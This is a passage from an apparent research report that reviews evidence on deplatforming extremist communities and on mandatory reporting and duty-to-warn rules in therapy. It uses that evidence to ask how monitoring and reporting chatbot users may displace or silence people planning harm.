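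One study compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The chance that a Parler user would visit Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Overall use of fringe sites did not change significantly, and the study showed no sign of the steep drop seen in the Reddit studies. It could have missed a modest fall because the sample was small, and it covered six very unusual weeks in American politics.

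Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people they dislike, survived an even broader attempt to remove it. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She campaigned for technology companies to drop the site, and over the following weeks several did, beginning with Cloudflare, which had protected it from attacks meant to knock it offline. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the forum and its offshoots until the end of 2022.

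Kiwi Farms was offline for a week in September and another in October. Each time, discussion moved to its Telegram channels, then returned when the forum came back. The main rival forum gained no detectable activity. By December, Kiwi Farms had about half as many posts and daily users as before. It later recovered from further attacks and in mid-2023 moved mainly to the dark web, where special software hides a site's location.

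Vu and colleagues report that 87 per cent of casual members left, compared with about half of the core members, the 9 per cent who had written 80 per cent of the posts. It is believable that casual members left at a higher rate, but the 87 per cent figure is misleading because the two groups together include every account that had posted since 2013. Someone who lost interest in 2016 is therefore counted as having left because of the campaign. The halving of daily activity is the better measure of the campaign's effect.

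*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) has the longest follow-up of banned individuals. It examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, using people whom platforms banned later as the comparison group. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page were 43 per cent lower. However, searches reflect the curiosity of the general public, and loyal followers who already know where to find an influencer don't need to search for them.

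Users banned from Twitter were more active on Gettr, a right-wing alternative, and stayed longer than similar users who still had accounts on both platforms, according to *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023). The comparison covers only verified users, who tend to have an audience to post for.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the company removed. Reddit's banned groups lost a huge site where strangers came across them by accident, and their replacements were harder to find. Parler's users had already moved to a fringe platform, and several similar services were open to them. A banned influencer loses the people who watched out of habit. It makes sense that attention and recruitment fall most when a ban cuts someone off from a mainstream audience, and that total use falls least when a close substitute is easy to reach.

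The studies also count different things. Both Reddit studies count people who post, so a member who moved to a new site but only read it would appear to have quit. They also follow each group to only one destination. After Reddit banned r/Incels, many members gathered in another subreddit, r/Braincels, which had more than 50,000 users before Reddit banned it too. Members who went there are missing from the figures for the new incel website. The true fall in incel activity must therefore have been smaller than 73 per cent, though nobody has worked out by how much. The Parler study counts visits to many sites, which probably explains much of why it found no overall fall.

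The measured effects of a removal also depend on when researchers look. Kiwi Farms was inactive in late September 2022 but had partly recovered by December. After the Capitol attack, Twitter suspended Trump and about 70,000 other accounts, and the effects changed direction over time. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked Americans who had taken part in a survey before the suspensions. The news these people shared became more extreme immediately afterwards, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. A matched group on Reddit did not show the same pattern, so news events alone are less likely to explain the change.

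The evidence that users became more moderate over the long term is incomplete, because 443 of the study's 1,778 accounts were inactive by April 2022. Conservatives were more likely to be among them. Buntain and Snegovaya can't tell whether these people had left Twitter, deleted their accounts or stopped posting. If the angriest users went quiet, the remaining users would look more moderate as a group even if nobody had changed their mind.

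### Who left, and who only disappeared

Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, analysed about 20,000 users of two banned subreddits, r/The_Donald and r/FatPeopleHate. About 23 per cent of the r/The_Donald users and 11 per cent of the r/FatPeopleHate users started posting on a fringe site. Users were more likely to move if their earlier posts had been more toxic or emotional, and if they had taken part in fewer other subreddits. Personal connections to other members didn't predict who moved, but they did predict which movers also kept using Reddit. Among those who moved from r/The_Donald, the more toxic users were also more likely to leave Reddit altogether.

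So Reddit lost sight of some of its most hostile users first. That is discouraging for misuse monitoring, but hostility is easy to notice, and a person careful enough to be dangerous may never have shown it. The study provides little evidence about members who had kept quiet on Reddit.

It is also likely to miss people who wanted to hide, because, like most of this research, it recognises a person on a second site by the username. The migration records in *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset on bans made for other researchers, also rely on usernames. Someone who wants old friends to find him has reason to keep his username, but someone who fears the police has good reason to change it, and in the data he then looks the same as a person who quit.

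Some of the users who disappeared after the bans did quit their movement, or at least began to. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied r/exredpill, a subreddit where men help one another leave the "manosphere", a family of anti-feminist movements that includes the incels. After Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, the number of its members who posted in r/exredpill for the first time rose by 95 per cent. After the ban of r/MGTOW, a forum for men who renounce relationships with women, the equivalent number rose by 23 per cent. The researchers compared r/exredpill with 48 subreddits that had similar users, and they checked that the newcomers had not come to attack the forum.

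Reddit had earlier "quarantined" the same communities, hiding them from search and showing visitors a warning before they entered. Quarantining had little or no such effect. People who can still reach the group seem to have less reason to reconsider.

The percentages represent fewer people than they suggest. The recovery forum had 12,720 users in the periods studied, while the two banned communities had more than 170,000 between them. A first post there also marks only the start of recovery. The finding shows that disappearance from an extremist forum is sometimes good news, but not how often. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) quotes an estimate that about 15 per cent of affected users left Reddit for good after it banned some 2,000 communities in 2020. Nobody knows how many of them lost interest and how many carried on elsewhere.

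### What overseers could still see

Many of those who moved to fringe sites also kept posting on the large platform, where they remained visible. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, identified 1,478 members of three banned subreddits who posted both on Reddit and on the fringe site that replaced their forum. They matched each of them with a similar member who stayed on Reddit alone. Both groups became more toxic on Reddit after the ban, but those who used both sites did so faster, by 20 to 41 per cent depending on the community. They also spent more time in other controversial subreddits.

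Russo and colleagues conclude that the fringe sites made these people worse. That may be right, but people who seek out a fringe site may already be getting worse, and matching them on their past posts can't rule this out. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, because these users produced more signals on the moderated site than before, even though they could say anything on the unmoderated one.

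The fringe sites were public too, so anyone could read Voat, including the police. A group that stayed together there was easier to find than one that scattered among other users. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, found that close-knit groups such as the QAnon followers gathered in their own forums, while looser ones spread into general forums about games, jokes and technology. Toxicity in those general forums doubled over the years, although in most months fewer than 5 per cent of newcomers became central figures there. The researchers treated everyone who arrived after a ban as a possible migrant, so some of these people had nothing to do with Reddit's bans.

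Telegram is harder to monitor because it combines public channels, which anyone can follow, with private groups that people join by invitation. It became the preferred platform of Islamic State supporters after Twitter and Facebook began expelling them (Gluck, 2020, *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram*). Their presence on Telegram was therefore already the result of one round of displacement when another began there.

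In November 2019 Europol, the European Union's police agency, flagged more than 26,000 items of Islamic State material to nine online companies in a joint operation with 12 countries (Eurojust, *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda*, 2019). Telegram went much further than it had in a similar operation a year earlier, removing 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November alone (BBC, *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*). At the end of the operation a Belgian prosecutor told reporters that, as far as the authorities knew, "IS is not present on the internet anymore" (WNYC, *Islamic State 'Not Present On The Internet Anymore' Following European Operation*).

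*How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, draws on 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. CREST found that the 2018 operation had only a modest effect, but that the 2019 operation sharply reduced both the number of posts and the number of people posting, an effect that had not worn off by the time of writing. However, in February 2020 Gluck described the network as broken up and adapting so that it could stay on Telegram, and that July GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, noted that supporters had managed to keep a presence there.

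Counts like CREST's include only posts in channels that researchers have found or been able to join, a limitation that the Reddit studies mostly avoid. If supporters regroup behind new invitation links, the count falls even if the conversation continues. The lasting drop probably reflects real disruption, because a propaganda network that outsiders can't find has failed at its main purpose, but researchers can't tell from the figures how much private planning survived.

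Removal from large platforms affects propaganda and planning differently. The Program on Extremism's *Encrypted Extremism*, a study of more than 630 English-language channels that supported Islamic State, describes how closed groups protected supporters but made recruitment difficult, while reaching out through public sites exposed them. Researchers and police officers also want different things. When a channel disappears, someone who wants to stop recruitment should be glad, but an investigator who has been reading it loses a source.

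The closest case in this literature to a change in monitoring, rather than a ban, also involves Telegram. In 2024 French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, and the company announced that it would start cooperating with the authorities on illegal content. Neo-Nazi groups that advocate terrorism began to move to a decentralised, encrypted service, according to *Telegram's legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024) by ISD, a think tank that tracks extremism. ISD had been following the groups and declined to name the new service to avoid advertising it.

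One group that taught others how to avoid detection had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram. It began moving to a new service on 16 September and had nearly 1,000 subscribers there, under 8 per cent of its Telegram total, when ISD published *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*. This doesn't show that the rest were deterred, because the move was recent, many subscribers had probably never done more than read, and some must have been journalists or police. The few who followed at once, to a service that was clumsier to use, may well have been the ones who most needed secrecy. ISD could still count them and knew where they had gone.

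### When the refuge belongs to the police

Criminals who wanted greater secrecy once bought phones that police were monitoring. In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to organised criminals. A distributor of those phones then offered the FBI Anom, a new model he was developing. The FBI and the Australian police arranged to receive every message in readable form, and the distributor sold the phones through his existing contacts.

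Anom grew because the police closed its competitors. European police broke into the EncroChat phone network in 2020, and American prosecutors charged the head of another network, Sky Global, in March 2021. Anom had about 3,000 active users before the Sky case and close to 9,000 within a few months, according to an FBI affidavit made public that June. By the time the police revealed the operation, they had collected about 27 million messages from about 12,000 phones. They arrested more than 800 people.

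In this case, displacement increased the number of people under observation. The users believed nobody was monitoring them, so they wrote openly about drug shipments and murders. Precision was also very high, unlike on an ordinary chatbot, because few people without something to hide would pay for a phone that did little except send secret messages.

The operation worked because the police secretly controlled the service people fled to, and because those people had to communicate with one another and so needed a shared network that somebody could infiltrate. These two conditions rarely occur together. The operation also stopped working the day the police announced it. Future buyers of secret phones now have to wonder who runs them, which may deter some and will teach others to say less.

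### How a lone chatbot user differs

To stay together, a banned community has to tell its members where to go next, usually in public, and it can't hide too well if it wants recruits. Most of what researchers and police could still see after a ban came from these efforts to keep and recruit members. Someone who uses a chatbot to think through an attack doesn't need an audience or recruits, so he can use a new name or stay anonymous, and change services without telling anyone.

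For the same reason, the large falls in activity after Reddit's bans probably don't carry over. Those groups shrank because newcomers stopped finding them and casual members couldn't be bothered to follow. A chatbot answers one user as readily as a million, and the next chatbot will do so too. Parler's users, with several similar services to choose from, are a closer match than Reddit's, and their overall use of fringe sites did not measurably fall. (How good the alternatives are for someone leaving an AI service is a question of its own.)

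Isolation may make some chatbot users less likely to switch services. QAnon followers moved to Voat partly to rebuild their old community, which a chatbot user doesn't have. Someone who was only venting may not bother to look for another service. We can't tell from these studies how common that is, because their subjects had all joined a group.

A ban also pushes out different people than monitoring does. When Reddit closes a forum, every member has to react, including the lazy and the indifferent. Users of a monitored AI service can stay, and those who leave do so because they expect to be caught or dislike being watched. People with something to hide therefore probably make up a larger share of those who leave over monitoring than of those displaced by a ban. Telegram's announcement in 2024 fits that expectation, but it is one case without a comparison group.

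Users who stay on a platform may also change their behavior, which studies of banned groups hardly address. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that after Parler came back with stricter rules, existing users' posts became less toxic by every measure the researchers applied. These users also linked to fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, but they shared more links to questionable sources overall. An overseer who tracked only their language would have seen a clear improvement. It is impossible to tell from their posts whether they had changed their views or only how they expressed them.

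## What people stop telling therapists and doctors when disclosures are reported

Talking to a therapist resembles talking to a chatbot more closely than posting on an extremist forum does, because the person talks in private and the listener usually learns of a dangerous plan only if that person mentions it. American therapists can't always keep what they hear confidential. *Mandatory reporting* laws require certain professionals to tell the authorities about specified harms they learn of, such as child abuse. A *duty to warn* requires a therapist to warn or protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Both give patients a reason to avoid therapy or to withhold information from their therapist.

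### A clinic where disclosures stopped

The sharpest drop in disclosures in this research occurred at the Johns Hopkins Sexual Disorders Clinic in Baltimore. Since 1964, Maryland had required psychiatrists to report abuse they suspected after examining or interviewing a child. In 1988 the state also required them to report abuse that adult patients admitted they had committed during treatment, and in 1989 it added abuse committed before treatment.

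Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, and two colleagues studied the effects of the changes (Berlin, Malin and Dean, 1991, *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children*). Before the first change, an average of 21 patients a year disclosed abuse during treatment, but none did afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. In the ten years before the second change, 73 men referred themselves to the clinic, about seven a year. Afterwards, no one did. Because the clinic had no disclosures to report, it identified no additional abused children under the wider reporting duty.

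In the formula for users seen, the 1988 law cut d, the share of people who reveal what they are doing, and the 1989 law cut k, the share who come at all. The numbers are small, but chance probably doesn't explain the drop in self-referrals. If men had kept referring themselves at random at a rate of seven a year, a year with none would occur about once in 1,100 years. The drop also lasted. Berlin wrote in *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (Psychiatric Times, 2014) that self-referrals had been "nearly zero" ever since, and that disclosures in therapy were similarly rare.

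How far the result applies elsewhere is less clear. It comes from one clinic, and Berlin was an open critic of the laws. The clinic also had to tell patients about the reporting duty before treating them, so each man was told in person that an admission would go to the authorities, which is more direct notice than people get of most laws that affect them.

Some men may have entered treatment through a lawyer instead of referring themselves, and a count of self-referrals would miss them. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) describes a memo in which a prominent Maryland psychiatrist warned patients about the new rule and suggested a way around it. It advised men who had molested children and wanted treatment to first see a lawyer, who could refer them to the clinic. Attorney-client privilege would then cover what they disclosed, and nobody would have to report it.

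Maryland did not require psychiatrists to report patients who had only viewed or exchanged child pornography, and Berlin says some of these people sought treatment. He believes they would have stayed away if the law had covered them too. He gives no figures, but this rough comparison supports the idea that the men the law did cover were reacting to the reporting rule and had not simply lost interest in therapy.

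Berlin and his colleagues showed that the clinic lost information when patients stopped disclosing abuse, but they did not measure whether more children were abused as a result. Berlin argues that clinicians could at least do something while patients were talking. For example, one man admitted to touching a child's thigh and feeling aroused, and the clinic could start working with him early. But the 21 patients a year who disclosed abuse had committed it while they were already in treatment, so treatment had not stopped them, and before 1988 the clinic did not have to report their admissions.

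Other experts drew different lessons. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was laws covering abuse from years earlier, where the child might no longer be at risk. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught clinicians about reporting, said psychiatrists tended to see only their client's side. She wanted to keep the reports but have the authorities give abusers credit for coming forward, so that they would have less to lose by disclosing.

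### The Tarasoff rulings

The duty to warn comes from a case in which a therapist reported a patient to the police before the patient killed someone. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar for a psychiatric assessment. Officers picked him up, decided he was not dangerous, told him to stay away from her and let him go. He never returned to therapy, and that October he killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

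Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled twice. In 1974 it held that the therapists had a duty to warn her. It also held that the police could be liable, on the theory that their bungled detention had put Poddar off therapy and so added to the danger (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, *Warning Third Parties*, 1993). In 1976, after a rehearing, the court dropped the duty on the police and replaced the therapists' duty with a broader one, to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". A warning is one way to meet that duty. A 2013 California law confirmed that therapists who warn the victim and the police are immune from liability, but that they may protect the victim by other means (*No duty to warn in California*, 2014).

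This report's question had already arisen in the 1974 ruling. Reporting Poddar to the police ended the only conversations in which he was known to be talking about the killing, and the police did nothing useful with the information.

Most states adopted some version of the duty. Some require therapists to act, while others only permit it, by shielding therapists from lawsuits if they break confidentiality. A few states have no rule. Critics predicted from the start that patients would stop talking about violence or stop coming to therapy, and that therapists would turn away dangerous patients.

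### Whether the laws led to more homicides

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested the prediction with homicide figures. States adopted their laws in different years, so he could compare the change in each state's homicide rate after its law with the change in states where the law stayed the same. In simplified form, his model is:

ln(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × permissive duty + controls + state effects + year effects

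Each of the two duty variables is 1 in years when a state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The state effects account for lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effects for national swings in crime. The controls include unemployment, police spending, other crimes and a measure of crack cocaine use. α is then the average change in homicides that followed a mandatory law. Edwards estimated an increase of about 5 per cent, or 0.4 extra homicides per 100,000 people a year. This is a net figure, since any murders that warnings prevented would already have lowered it.

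Edwards suggests that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists avoid risky patients or explain the law so clearly that patients keep quiet. Each of these leaves a dangerous person untreated. He doesn't test which of them happened.

*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), an earlier full version of the study, covers 1981 to 2003. It estimates that the homicide rate rose by 5.8 per cent (margin of error about zero to 12 per cent) when a law is counted from the year it passed, and by 4.5 per cent (about 1 to 8 per cent) when it is counted from the following year. A draft from January 2010 had put the increase at 9.5 per cent, according to the abstract reposted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010). The estimate roughly halved between drafts, so it depends a good deal on how the researcher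 builds the model.

Some of his checks support him. The increase was larger, roughly 10 to 13 per cent, when he left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the extra killings were by patients who threaten people they know. Homicides did not start rising before the laws passed, and the laws did not predict car theft, larceny or robbery. Laws made by courts had a similar effect to laws passed by legislatures, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply reacting to rising crime.

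Edwards also checked manslaughter, reasoning that a duty to warn shouldn't affect it because it is mostly unplanned. This check fails, at least in the dissertation. The main manslaughter table repeats nearly every figure from the homicide table, apparently through a copying error. A second table, which dates the laws from lower-court rulings, shows no clear effect of mandatory laws, but its margins of error are too wide to rule out a 5 per cent rise.

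Edwards's classification of the laws is also open to dispute. In Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina, courts had only suggested that they would impose a duty in a suitable case. His main estimate treats these four states as having a mandatory duty. When he estimated their effect separately, homicides by non-strangers were 16 to 18 per cent lower after the rulings. Four states are too few to show that the rulings saved lives, but the decrease doesn't fit the theory.

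*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) compares two classifications of state laws. Drawing on Edwards's database, it counts 33 states with a mandatory duty. Herbert and Young's 2002 review, *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, counted 27 and treated states such as Alabama and Georgia as having no guidance. Two careful readings of the same laws thus differ on about six states, in a study with only 51 jurisdictions.

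What patients heard about the law may also not have matched the law itself. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76 per cent of psychologists picked the wrong description of their own state's duty, many believing it went further than it did. If therapists in states without a strict duty were warning patients as though they had one, the comparison between states would understate the effect. If therapists in strict states were saying nothing, it is hard to see how patients could have reacted to the duty.

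The timing of the laws is a more serious problem, because many date from the second half of the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides much more in some places than in others. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use, so he combined drug deaths for the earlier years with federal arrests for the later ones. His estimate of the laws' effect could include any effect of crack that this index misses.

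The size of the effect is also surprising. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share was similar and only those people changed their behaviour, they would have to commit 50 per cent more homicides to raise the total by 5 per cent. Edwards replies, in effect, that the group should include people who would have been in treatment without the law. That makes the figure easier to believe, but many potentially violent people would have to have known about the duty and avoided therapy because of it.

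A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found that the laws were associated with about 9 per cent more suicides among teenagers and no change among adults. The adult result fits poorly with the homicide study, because adult suicides should probably have risen too if the laws had kept many adults out of therapy.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Edwards's homicide study. It is weak evidence that the mandatory laws increased homicides, and somewhat better evidence that they did not prevent many, because even the lower ends of its main estimates leave hardly any room for a fall. The study provides less evidence about permissive laws. Their estimated effect was close to zero, but with a margin of error of about 10 per cent either way, so Edwards's advice that states switch to a permissive rule goes beyond what he found.

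### What therapists did and what they noticed

Studies of individual therapists show that the duty rarely led to a report. McNiel, Binder and Fulton (1998), in *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*, reviewed all 337 notifications that police in San Francisco, a city of about 750,000 people, received under the California law between 1986 and 1990. In 1988, the police received 81 notifications, while the city's hospitals held 3,777 patients on emergency commitments because they seemed dangerous to others.

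Half the notifications came from psychiatric hospitals and another 22 per cent from crisis clinics. Only 7 per cent came from doctors' offices, where critics had expected the duty to do the most damage. McNiel and colleagues concluded that fears of a massive intrusion into private practice had not come true.

That conclusion is about what therapists did. The low number of reports could also mean that patients in private practice had learned to keep quiet, and the study has no figures from before the law. The commitments are more reassuring, since thousands of people judged dangerous were still coming to the attention of clinicians. But a patient in crisis can be committed without confiding in anyone, for example after frightening relatives or shouting threats in an emergency room.

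Rosenhan and colleagues surveyed 872 therapists by post in 1987. Sixty per cent thought that patients became at least somewhat more reluctant to reveal certain things once they knew the therapist might tell a third party, although only 13 per cent gave an unqualified yes. Seventy-two per cent believed that no patient had ever left therapy because of that possibility. If these impressions are right, patients withhold information much more often than they leave.

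These are only impressions, though, and they could overstate or understate the harm. Therapists disliked the ruling and so had a reason to exaggerate, as Edwards points out about such surveys. But therapists also can't count thoughts that patients never mention, or people who never make an appointment.

Therapists also changed their behaviour. About 46 per cent said they avoided potentially dangerous patients, and 40 per cent of those, or nearly one in five of all the therapists, gave fear of liability as at least part of the reason. The fear was out of proportion to the risk. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, by Soulier, Maislen and Beck, found 70 appeal cases over two decades, of which plaintiffs won six. That count excludes private settlements and trials that weren't appealed.

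Only 22 per cent of therapists always told patients that they might disclose what was said in therapy. About half raised it when a patient threatened violence, by which time the patient had already revealed the danger. This may explain much of the difference from Maryland, where the clinic had to announce the rule before patients spoke.

Rosenhan and colleagues also thought that the timing of this discussion affected whether patients left. They reported, for instance, that half of the therapists who felt they had lost patients were ones who raised disclosure after a threat. But their figures for these therapists add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to show how the group was divided, not how often each approach cost somebody a patient. Set beside the figures for the whole sample, they reveal almost no difference:

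| When the therapist raises possible disclosure | All therapists | Therapists who felt they had lost patients |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of therapy | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| During therapy | 12.8% | 8.5% |
| When the patient asks | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| When the patient threatens violence | 51.4% | 50.2% |

Therapists could give more than one answer in the first column, so the match is approximate. Still, the survey gives no good reason to think an early warning drives more patients away than a late one. It has no data on whether early or late warnings lead patients to hide more.

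### When therapy continued after a warning

Patients may keep talking to a therapist who has reported them. Binder and McNiel (1996), in *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, interviewed 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco. The 22 who had issued a warning said that in most cases it had little effect on the therapy or improved it. In an older study that Johnson and colleagues cite, therapists who had discussed the warning with the patient beforehand reported a good effect or none, while warnings given without the patient's knowledge damaged the relationship. Carlson, Friedman and Riggert drew a similar conclusion from case histories in *The Duty to Warn/Protect*.

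This evidence is biased towards favorable results. The clinicians judged their own work, and nobody asked the patients. Many of Binder and McNiel's cases came from hospital wards and emergency rooms, which patients can't simply leave. Therapists may also be more willing to discuss a warning with calm patients who already trust them, in which case the trust would explain both the discussion and the good result. All of these patients had spoken up, so the studies leave out anyone who kept quiet because of the duty to warn.

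### Germany's promise of confidentiality

Germany has tried the opposite approach with the kind of men who stopped coming to the Baltimore clinic. The Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which began in Berlin in 2005, advertised free, confidential therapy to people with a sexual interest in children. *Dunkelfeld*, or "dark field", is the German term for offences the authorities never learn about. Under German law, a therapist who reported a patient's past abuse would be breaking confidentiality. *Mandated or Voluntary Treatment of Men Who Committed Child Sexual Abuse* (von Franqué and Briken, 2021) describes this protection as limited to clients who pose no acute risk of abuse in the present.

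*The German Dunkelfeld Project* (Beier, Grundmann and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project interviewed 596 men in its first years, between 2005 and 2011, and found 319 eligible. The project excluded anyone with a current criminal case. Of the 291 eligible men whose history was known, 257 admitted to an offence. Of those 257, 151 had sexually abused a child and the rest had only used abusive images. The authorities had detected only 62 of the men.

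So a promise of confidentiality brought in offenders whom the police didn't know about, and they talked. The numbers aren't directly comparable with Baltimore's seven men a year, because the German project advertised nationally and drew on a much larger population. Some of the men might have come forward without the promise.

Whether the therapy worked is much less certain. Beier and colleagues planned a randomised trial but dropped it, partly because they thought it wrong to make distressed and possibly dangerous men wait. They compared 53 men who had completed a year of group therapy with 22 who had spent about a year on the waiting list. The treated men reported better control of their impulses and fewer attitudes that excuse abuse, while the men on the waiting list did not change. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they kept offending, and neither group's offending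 changed significantly over the year.

Of 25 treated men who had previously abused a child, 5 reported doing so again during therapy. The incidents ranged from voyeurism and showing children pornography to one case of genital touching. Of 32 men who had used abusive images, 29 continued to use them. Another five men with no history of using such images reported doing so, and Beier and colleagues could not rule out that they had learned how from others in the group. The authorities detected none of these offences.

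The paper nevertheless concludes that therapy can "reduce related behaviors", which its comparison doesn't show. The sample was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and 38 men dropped out of treatment. Von Franqué and Briken note that other researchers have criticised the project's claims about effectiveness and efficiency.

Their own study, from the Hamburg clinic in what is now a national network, compared 22 men who had come voluntarily with 22 whom the courts had sent. All had abused a child. Both groups carried a similar risk of reoffending at the start and improved by similar amounts, in their therapists' judgement. The study had no untreated group, so it can't show that therapy caused the improvement. It suggests that voluntary patients are not just the harmless ones, and that men under legal supervision can make progress too. The network is still testing its methods. Hannover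 Medical School's *Don't become an offender* (2025) sought participants for a study of short-term therapy.

The Hamburg clinic also found that people reacted to much weaker threats than a police report. Until 2011 health insurers paid for voluntary treatment, so the clinic had to send them each client's name and diagnosis, which troubled some clients. Even after the clinic joined the confidential network, 115 of the 563 people who contacted it over the next few years emailed without saying where they lived and then declined to talk by phone. Some may have feared being identified, but they may equally have changed their minds.

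Confidentiality therefore gave the therapists information that the police lacked, but limited what anyone could do with it. When men reported abusing children while in therapy, the project gave them individual treatment plans, offered drugs that reduce sexual urges and took steps to protect the children. Beier and colleagues suggest that the certainty of not being prosecuted may have kept some men from improving. That certainty was also why the men admitted the abuse. A reporting rule would have removed both effects, and we can't tell from the study which mattered more to the children.

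### Victims and people who have done nothing

Reporting rules can also discourage people who pose no danger from seeking help. In interviews from 2026, the rules had deterred 16 of 21 adolescent survivors of sexual assault from seeking formal help. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. These teenagers had no crime of their own to hide, but they stood to lose control over who knew and what happened next.

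Berlin describes similar conflicts in psychiatry. Some children don't want a parent to go to prison or appear on a sex offender register. In many places a psychiatrist must also report abuse an adult patient suffered as a child, even when the patient objects. Berlin still thinks most psychiatrists would understand the reason for reporting what a child tells them, because that child may need treatment and others may be in danger.

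People who fear their own impulses may stay away as well. Berlin cites an anonymous online survey by the organisation B4U-ACT of 193 people attracted to children. Forty per cent were interested in professional help. When giving reasons for not seeking it, 57 per cent said they feared that a therapist would not keep their feelings confidential. Some expected to be reported even if they had never touched a child, although the law doesn't require this. But 85 per cent feared that a therapist would misunderstand them, so confidentiality alone would probably not have led most of them to seek help. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

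### What reporting achieves

Even Berlin, one of the best-known critics of reporting laws, writes that they have led to many abused children being identified and treated. He objects only to applying them to admissions by adult patients. When a child or a worried mother tells a psychiatrist about abuse, the offender can't prevent a report by keeping quiet.

The evidence on how much harm reporting laws prevent is limited. In a survey that Peters cites, 40 per cent of 1,196 professionals admitted that they had at some time failed to report abuse or neglect. Counting the reports they did make would not show how much harm the laws prevent, because a count leaves out what happened to the children afterwards.

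The most direct evidence on the duty to warn comes from Binder and McNiel's trainees. In almost half of their cases, they couldn't reach the intended victim and told only the police. In nearly three quarters of the cases where they did reach the victim, the victim already knew about the threat. Most of those they reached still said they would take more care, though some refused to believe the patient would hurt them. A warning may do some good even when the person already knows about the threat, but nobody followed up to see whether these people were safer.

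Police are also often poorly prepared to act on warnings. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey of officers in Michigan and North Carolina at the end of the 1990s, in which only 3 per cent had heard of the Tarasoff ruling. Forty-five per cent of stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional, but only 24 per cent of officers said their station had a policy on when and how to warn a potential victim. In San Francisco, where a specialised police unit handled the notifications, 14 per cent of the patients had a later arrest on record, but the records didn't show whether the arrest was related to the threat. These figures give little support to the assumption in the earlier invented example that police attention ends half of all plans.

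### From the therapist's office to the chatbot

The Maryland result is probably close to the worst case for an AI company. Those patients were admitting to crimes they had already committed, and the clinic had warned each of them that it would report them. A user who fantasises about an attack has often committed no crime, and OpenAI refers only a small number of cases. Users also learn about the monitoring only from the news or a ban, if at all. Many will therefore talk as freely as the patients whose therapists mentioned disclosure only after a threat.

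The Tarasoff laws are a closer match to AI monitoring because they concern future violence and leave the therapist to judge how serious a threat is. The evidence that patients disclose less under these laws consists of therapists' impressions and a fragile estimate of the laws' effect on homicides. It makes some loss of disclosures likely but doesn't show that the loss is large.

However, some chatbot users want something different from the conversation than patients do. The men in Baltimore and Berlin came because they wanted to stop, and they had to describe the problem to get help with it. Someone who wants help with an attack may be able to get it in pieces without ever describing the whole plan, so he loses less by keeping quiet than a patient does. A user who talks to a chatbot because he is lonely or angry is more like a patient, and he would lose something by keeping quiet.

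When people stop disclosing, a company also has less to go on than a therapist does. A therapist can ask a follow-up question, notice that a patient looks agitated, talk to the family or arrange a hospital stay, and the San Francisco figures suggest that clinicians relied on such measures far more than on reports. The company has the text and the account's history. It could copy the practice of discussing a report with the person first, but a therapist has usually known the patient for some time and can judge how he will take it. A similar message from a company to a stranger might only prompt him to delete his account.

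The mistaken beliefs probably carry over best. Psychologists got their own state's law wrong, and some of the people in the B4U-ACT survey feared reports that no law required. Chatbot users have even less to go on, so what they hide will depend on what they think the company does, whatever its policy says. (How much people actually change what they type is a question with its own evidence.)

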